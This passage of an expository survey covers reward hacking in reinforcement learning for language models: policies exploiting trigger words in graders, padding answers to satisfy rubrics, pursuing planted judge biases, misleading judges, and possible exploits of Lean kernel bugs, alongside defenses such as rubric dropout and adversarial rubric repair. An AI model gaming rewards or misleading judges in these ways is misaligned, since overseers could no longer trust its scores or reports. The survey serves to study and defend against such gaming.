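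Both faults gave unearned reward, but they encouraged different behavior. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. Soon nearly every response passed, which left the policy no differences within groups to learn from, and progress stopped. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output. To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a trigger were better or worse than average before training. Common triggers found in worse responses led to collapse, and those found in better responses led to a plateau. Rare triggers found in worse responses tended to die out, because correct reasoning displaced them before the policy learned to use them. An exploit as rare as one in 10,000 can therefore ruin a run, but often won't. Against one judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of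 ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

A grader that makes fewer errors can even lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value, and training reached a plateau. They then made it stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the true value. The stricter checker had fewer false positives at the start of training but led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

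False negatives were much less harmful in these experiments because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen policy switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. The OLMo policy filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

When the correct checker was used in one step out of ten, a run that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker in every second step, and even then the policy usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

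Real graders can also have persistent faults that the policy doesn't exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incomplete tests in MBPP, where close to half of the undeserved reward went to wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and that the amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps. A missing test case is harder to exploit than a magic word because the policy would have to learn which bugs each problem's tests fail to catch.

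### Cheap judges in medicine, law and finance

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked how good a judge needs to be when no checker is available. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 judges to mark the responses against rubrics. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained Qwen3 models.

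Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge tested in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Gemma cost about 45 cents, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 in its more careful setup. The 1.0-point gap is somewhat optimistic, because Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing how its policies had scored. Choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with the expensive graders on at least 80% of criteria left an average gap of 2.7 points. On the full set of medical tasks, however, that strategy left a gap of 6.2 points and lost more than half of the possible improvement.

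Very weak judges made policies worse. After training with LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the expensive graders, the smallest policy scored well below where it started. More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B also ended below its starting score when it judged its own training. On the hard medical tasks, it agreed with the expensive graders about as well as Gemma 4 26B did, with both at about 0.76 on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall. Yet the policy trained with Gemma was among the best. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate the cause. One possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B, as a judge, missed the same kinds of errors it made as a policy.

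These results are weak evidence for replacing tests with a cheap judge in math or code. The study compared judges only with other judges, so it can't show how much reward accuracy they all lost relative to a real check. Models also did the final grading, and a policy that learned to score well with one model could have scored well with the others too. Two human experts found no errors in Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, but the sample was only 50. The study also didn't systematically repeat runs, so some of the small gaps may be due to chance.

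### When random rewards raise scores

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the rewards were accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so by the earlier formula the policy should have learned nothing.

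*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO itself, which favors habits the model already has. The algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability, often keeping it within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 hits the upper limit at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never hits it, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards push the model, on net, toward what it usually writes.

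One such habit is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code. It can't run the code, but it tends to be more accurate when it writes it. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on Interconnects, reports that training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with such code from about 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models don't have the same habit, and Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards helped them little or made them worse.

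Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training triggers memorized answers. There is good reason to suspect memorization. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model was trained. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and its analysis suggests that the bias from the limit is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The instruction may bring out useful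 behavior that random updates happen to reinforce.

If training with a judge raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points, random rewards might have raised it as much. Checking this requires a control run with random rewards, and preferably also a second model family and problems newer than the model. The concern applies to most of this field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. It also applies to noise experiments, because a model that improves with random rewards will look very tolerant of noisy ones.

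A direct comparison with a checker is more informative, but only if the two runs end differently. If a policy gets worse with a judge and better with a checker, as in Wang's experiments on GSM8K, the source of the reward probably caused the difference. If both runs improve equally, the judge may be as good as the checker, or the model may have been able to improve without either.

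## How do models exploit rubrics that only a judge enforces?

Plesner and colleagues used cheap judges to grade medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. Even when a judge answers only narrow questions, a policy can exploit its mistakes on individual criteria and anything the rubric leaves out.

### The reward formula

Suppose criterion k has weight w_k, and the judge's mark g_k is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

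$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns a criterion's weight by having a desirable property or lacking an undesirable one. The reward is the earned weight divided by the total weight, so it stays between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented rubric for the two median programs, with the marks that a perfectly accurate judge would give:

| Criterion | Weight | Program A | Program B |
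|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two middle values of an even-length list | +5 | not met | met |
| Has a docstring | +2 | met | not met |
| Uses descriptive names | +2 | met | not met |
| Explains its steps in comments | +1 | met | not met |
| Changes the caller's list | −2 | not met | not met |

The weights add up to 12. Program A, which is wrong, gets 2 + 2 + 1 for style and 2 for leaving the list alone, so its reward is 7/12, or 0.58. Program B, which is correct, gets 5 + 2, so its reward is also 0.58. The policy would learn nothing from a GRPO group of just these two programs.

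If the judge wrongly credits Program A with handling even-length lists, A's reward rises to 1 and the update favors the wrong program. Doubling the weight of the first criterion would put B ahead, by 0.71 to 0.41, as long as the judge marks that criterion correctly. If it repeats the mistake, A still gets 1.

### Credit for things that are not there

Most research on how policies exploit rubrics comes from medicine, science and instruction following, where no checker can verify the answers. The studies therefore compare the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger judges.

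*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers on the same criteria but had no effect on the reward. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

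Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
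| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weak judge could come from inconsistent scoring rather than exploitation. A judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently gives some false new credits at every measurement, and these make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving. But inconsistency would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

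For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The figures for the stronger judge may overstate its mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, all with F1 scores of around 0.80. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore be defensible.

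Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 rejected credits from the four runs and used language models to describe and sort the causes:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. A coding equivalent would be crediting "validates the input and raises an error for an empty list" when the program only validates the input.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In a proof, this could be a case that the judge fills in for itself.
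- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. A judge of code might accept any retry loop where the criterion asks for longer waits between attempts.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The grading prompt already told both judges to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions may not stop them from accepting partly met criteria. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would probably help.

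Consulting three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop earlier.

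### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only reward what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it.

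On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics encouraged this growth. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% went to criteria that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every false statement it might make. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, and its extra errors lower its score only a little.

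One weakness of this comparison is that the prompt for judging without a rubric favored shorter answers. It asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. The analysis also shows only that length, errors and rubric scores rose together, not that the rubric caused the errors. Still, the comparison is consistent with a smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026). After training on rubric rewards for instruction following, the policy improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

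Training with the stronger judge reduced the damage. Overall quality, as rated without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

A test suite is also incomplete, but padding doesn't help a program pass it. Program A would return 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 no matter how many comments the policy added.

### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias. Their reward was a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. Because they recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when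 the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one of instruction following and one of medical conversations. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. On the medical dataset, it began exploiting the blessing phrases at step 68 and self-praise at step 460. On the instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting self-praise at step 478. In the other two runs, the policy may have used the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

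Wang and colleagues found that policies discovered a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training then makes the feature more common, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at the start, so the policy took longer to discover the bias toward it. This is a concern for coding rubrics because comments, tests and tidy structure probably accompany good code. If a judge overrates them, policies would likely discover that bias early.

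Exploitation spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, but it produced each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Exploitation of the format bias spread much more slowly than exploitation of the other three.

A bias discovered late could still do harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

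Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when the exploitation began. It could read a training run's prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores and run its own analyses, but it wasn't told about the planted bias. The better of two versions compared early and late answers and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

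### Policies that mislead several judges

The main evidence of exploitation in these studies comes from stronger judges, but a policy can learn to mislead them too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then used these judges to train policies on general instructions.

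Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up scoring high with that judge and low with GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their training judge and GPT-OSS-120B, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write responses that misled the judges instead of doing the task. Revising GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to target this behavior didn't stop it. The same policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

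Liu and colleagues gave a non-reasoning 14B judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each instruction. The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies trained with the judge still exploited it.

These results weaken any claim of success based only on other models' verdicts. In math and code, a checker can test such a claim directly.

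### Dropping criteria at random

One proposed remedy is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. It scored all responses in a GRPO group against the same shortened rubric, so their scores remained comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to look well organized, from earning a reward every time.

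In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models during training on medical and science rubrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their quality on other benchmarks. Claude's score for the 8B medical model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it kept rising to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B models.

| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
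|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, although finding the peak requires a second judge or another outside measure. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

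Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score late in training than removing none, so more dropout isn't always better. An existing alternative, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group, scored lower still, at 27.0%.

Many rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria. If three of these each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three will be dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further for every model size and both subjects.

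If one criterion in a code rubric covers correctness, dropout may remove it from half of the updates, a drawback that these experiments could not reveal. Without its first criterion, the median rubric gives the wrong program a reward of 1 and the correct one 0.29. Dropout also can't help with a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

### Attacking rubrics before training

Another approach is to look for missing requirements before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad response that still meets every criterion. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the response got full marks. The revised rubric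 added a criterion about location.

They tested the rubrics on pairs of responses, counting how often the better one got the higher score. Average accuracy over nine sets was 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for Rubric Armor. The sets included two for math and two for code:

| Test set | Rubric written in one attempt | Rubric Armor |
|---|---|---|
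| JudgeBench, math | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| RM-Bench, math | 77.6% | 86.2% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0% | 71.7% |

The improvement was large in math and small in code, where the repaired rubrics still misranked more than a quarter of the pairs. A better list of requirements doesn't help much if the judge can't tell whether a program meets them.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the training used general chat requests, and GPT-4.1 judged all the results. The policies did well even when the scoring adjusted for length and style. This suggests that they were not just writing longer answers, but it is only indirect evidence that they exploited the rubrics less.

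*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics reward honesty when a task can't be done. Each task includes a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they don't support. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no trials on preventing infection. One criterion in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

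Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics written by 11 models were exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had been exploited on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so judges could enforce the right criteria once somebody had written them. Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. For Claude Opus 5, the rate on the 45 tasks fell from 36% to 22%.

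The absolute rates are uncertain because a model also decided which answers were dishonest. When Qin and colleagues replaced that model but kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the exploitation rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. The study didn't train any policies. It shows what an attacker who can read the rubric can do, whereas a policy in training has to find the same weaknesses by trial and error.

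### Rubric rewards in math and code

Some developers use rubrics in math because an answer matcher doesn't check the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trains a rubric-based reward model to catch solutions that reach the right answer by invalid steps. But a model can then exploit the reward for visible reasoning.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which gives each response a single rubric score. In 48.1% of its responses to 2025 AIME problems, the policy repeatedly rewrote and rechecked earlier steps, often without finishing. The rubric, unlike an answer matcher, gave credit for self-correction, so the policy kept correcting itself.

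A single score also rewards or penalizes every step in a response equally. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a judge found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Xie and colleagues therefore had the judge link each criterion to a step and adjusted only that step's reward, while also rewarding right answers. Looping fell to 26.5%, and average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 3.57 points higher than with single rubric scores. An answer check also helped produce the rubrics. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, the check separated the right solutions from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 wrote criteria based on the differences.

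*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) used rubrics to judge web pages, whose appearance and behavior are hard to cover with tests. When the judge only read the source code, policies could raise their scores by writing more of it. A judge that opened the page in a browser and used it like a visitor was harder to exploit this way, because extra code doesn't raise the score of a page that doesn't work.

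*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a coding rubric without tests. An agent explores a software project and writes a rubric for the task, then a judge uses it to score candidate repairs without running them. With one Qwen model, choosing repairs by these scores solved 54.2% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, at least 3.5 percentage points more than the other selection methods compared. But the rubric was only used to choose among finished repairs, and training a policy on the same scores would give it much more opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

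### A coding rubric, criterion by criterion

Many criteria in coding rubrics don't need a judge. Suppose a coding agent has to repair Program A, the faulty median function, and add tests. The rubric below is invented, but some of its criteria come from published rubrics. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that penalizes agents for skipping regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a judge to flag tests that cannot fail, trivial test inputs, and expected values copied from the code.

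| Criterion | Can a program decide it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the two middle values of an even-length list | Yes, for the inputs tried | Run the function and compare its outputs with known answers |
| Leaves the caller's list unchanged | Yes, for the inputs tried | Compare the list before and after the call |
| Has an accurate docstring | In part | Parse the file to see whether a docstring exists |
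| Ran the regression tests after the last edit | Yes | Search the log of commands, or simply run the tests again |
| Added tests that can fail | Yes, for this bug | Run the new tests on the original Program A |
| Chose test inputs that expose subtle errors | In part | Run the tests on versions with planted bugs and count how many they catch |
| Took expected values from the task, not the code | In part | Run the tests on a known correct solution |
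| Uses descriptive names | No | A judge has to read the code |
| Explains the repair clearly | No | A judge has to read the explanation |

A program can add a lot to a judge's assessment of the criterion about tests that can fail. A judge could easily accept tests for [7], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 5, 5, 9], the lists that Program A gets right, but running these tests on the original code shows that they don't detect the bug.

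The source of the expected values is harder to establish. If the agent copied the value 3 from Program A's output for [1, 2, 3, 4], the test will fail on a correct solution and expose the mistake. But if the copied value happens to be right, no run can show where it came from, so a judge would have to look for evidence in the log.

Some criteria require evidence that a judge can't get by reading text. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) analyzed 2,464 criteria for financial tasks and found some that require recalculating a figure from its inputs, or inspecting parts of a file that are lost when it is converted to text. Criteria about a program's running time or memory use have a similar problem, since measuring either is much more reliable than estimating it from the source code.

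In the five-item rubric for the two median programs, automated checks can decide the criteria on even-length lists, the docstring and the caller's list, which carry 9 of the 12 points. The judge then scores only the names and comments, worth 3 points. Program A earns between 4 and 7 points and Program B between 7 and 10, so a mistake by the judge cannot put Program A ahead of Program B.

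## What does a proof checker settle that a judge reading a proof does not?

A test suite cannot check a written proof, and an answer matcher can compare only its last line. Developers who want to reward correct proofs therefore either have a judge read the argument or have the policy write it in a formal language for a proof checker. A judge can grade almost any mathematical text but may overlook a gap that a proof checker would reject. To use a proof checker, though, someone must first state the problem formally.

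### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. It checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number and not a piece of text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, shown here with the names changed:

```
theorem swap_sides (x y : Nat) (same : x = y) : y = x := by
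  exact same.symm
```

The first line states the theorem that if x and y are natural numbers and `same` is a proof that x = y, then y = x. The second line proves it by reversing `same`. If that line were just `exact same`, Lean would reject the proof, because `same` proves x = y and the goal is y = x. Few human readers would object to this shortcut in a written proof.

The command `exact` is a tactic, and longer proofs use many tactics to work through the remaining goals. When no goals are left, Lean assembles the steps into a complete proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks this object against the rules of the logic. A tactic can find its step by any method, including a language model's guess, because the kernel rejects the result if the step is wrong.

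Checking is usually fast. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Very large proofs need more computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

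### When the kernel has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted even though it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel skipped a type check in certain nested definitions. An ill-typed expression hidden there was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the bug.

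A second, independently written checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, sees this as evidence against relying on second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. De Moura replies that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof, so the case supports running several checkers only if people keep them current.

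Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, assuming set theory is consistent. Its creator notes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that mathematicians used the kernel to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

A kernel bug would be the worst source of false positives in training, because a policy that found one could collect the reward on every problem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless explicitly told to. Only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the Collatz bug, so a training environment that bans such code would have blocked it.

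### Right answers with wrong proofs

An answer matcher can't replace a proof checker or a judge reading the proof, because a bad argument can reach a right answer. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and a response extrapolates from 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² to get 100², or 10,000. The answer is right, but three cases don't prove the pattern. The same reasoning would suggest that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

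*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists several common faults in models' proofs, including generalizing from small cases, assuming what they are supposed to prove, adding convenient conditions to the problem, and citing theorems that don't exist.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compares final-answer accuracy with proof correctness on 112 competition problems. When a solution also needed a correct proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Ranking the two models by final answers alone would have hidden most of this difference.

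### How judges compare with human graders

The full Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen human graders, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in national selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. About 43% were correct. Two people graded roughly a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then

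$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

which gives a p of about 5%.

GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 90.8% of the proofs in a test set, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. If its errors were independent of theirs, its true accuracy would be about 95%. But most disagreements between graders arose because one had missed an error, and a person and a model can easily both miss a subtle one. When they do, the model's wrong verdict is scored as correct.

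Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a judge can also score well on this test set without following the mathematics. They wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, accepts it if the text contains a row of three hyphens, and rejects everything else. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections. A policy trained with a judge that relied on such cues would learn to add hyphens.

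They then tested a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 204 harder proofs from 2025 competitions with more reliable labels. They also gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so they could find some of the judge's false positives without human grading. The table shows majority verdicts from five attempts.

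| Prompt for the judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Numerical answers: precision | Numerical answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemini agent | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training the judge | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Changing only the prompt tripled precision on proofs but lowered recall somewhat. With the general prompt, more than four out of five accepted proofs were wrong, partly because few proofs in this set were correct.

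Training the judge on human labels with GRPO more than doubled its precision on proofs. But precision barely rose on the numerical problems, where accepting solutions at random would have given 50%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mainly learned to recognize poor proof style, such as missing justifications, and became stricter. Showing the untrained judge the correct answer raised its precision on these problems to 92.3%, consistent with the earlier results on reference-based judges.

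Stronger judges still accept flawed proofs of hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A much weaker model had written all the proofs, and all were seriously flawed, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this. At that rate, a judge would accept two or three proofs in a GRPO group of 16 where all are wrong, and training would reinforce them.

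Small mistakes in otherwise good proofs may be the hardest to grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) focuses on proofs with such mistakes, using problems from the same olympiad, and measures how strongly each model's grades correlate with grades experts gave using mark schemes. A high correlation is only limited reassurance for training, because a judge can rank proofs well overall and still give full marks to a flawed one.

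### Training on judged proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a policy to write proofs in ordinary language using only judges. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A judge then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score is s and the judge's is s′, the judge's reward is

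$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this rule, a judge that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the judge's critiques too, and used those grades to train a second judge to rate whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiply the first judge's reward by this rating. On held-out proofs, the critiques' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the second judge, and the first had been trained to get high ratings from it, so expert grades would be stronger evidence.

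The policy had to write a proof and then assess it by the same standards. Provided that the response followed the required format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is now the judge's score for the proof, s′ the policy's own score for it, and m the grade for the policy's self-critique. If the judge gives a proof 0, the policy gets nothing for calling it perfect but up to 0.24 for admitting that it is wrong.

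This incentive depends on the judge being right. If the judge misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, a policy that also rates the proof perfect can get the full reward of 1, while a policy that reports the error gets only 0.76.

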